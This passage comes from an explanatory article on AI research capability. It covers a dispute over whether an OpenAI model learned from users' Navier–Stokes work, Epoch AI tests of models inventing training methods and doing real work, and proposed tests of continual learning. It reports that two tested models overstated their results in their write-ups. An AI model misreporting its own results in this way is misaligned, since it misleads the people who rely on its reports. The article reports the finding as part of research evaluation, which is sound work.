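There is also a dispute over whether the model had learned from a user. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on these sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products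 helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Live Science reported in September that, according to OpenAI, Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Even if older sessions did influence it, the new model would have learned from users of an earlier version rather than from its own users.

### What Epoch AI's tests show

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

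Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar when it gave agents research tasks without internet access. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

Poor learning is one possible explanation, since the agents had plenty of experimental results and made little use of them. But a lack of original ideas or poor judgement could lead to the same final score, and a developer might improve both before release. The October result is more relevant to Kokotajlo's forecast, which relies on AI systems speeding up the invention of new learning methods. These two models were far from inventing even one training method that people had already found. Success at Navier–Stokes doesn't directly carry over to inventing training methods, because an agent can find a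 flaw in a mathematical idea within minutes, while testing a training method takes expensive experiments with noisy results.

Epoch AI's November study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Most of the faults Epoch AI describes would be visible on the first day, unlike the failure to improve over time of Patel's hypothetical employee. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts, missed the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference fits Greenblatt's view that models are poor judges of what they produce. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Neither is known to update its weights in use, so something else must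 account for that gap.

Testing Patel's claim would require giving a model the same kind of work for months, with feedback from an editor or manager, and measuring how much it improved. Epoch AI suggests a quicker test using obscure games that models play badly at first, but where nothing obvious prevents them from improving. Because the games are unfamiliar, a model can't rely on what it learned in training. Running the same model with and without its notes, and then with updated weights, would show how much each kind of learning contributes. However, a game is much simpler than a job, where the requirements can change, for example when a new manager arrives.
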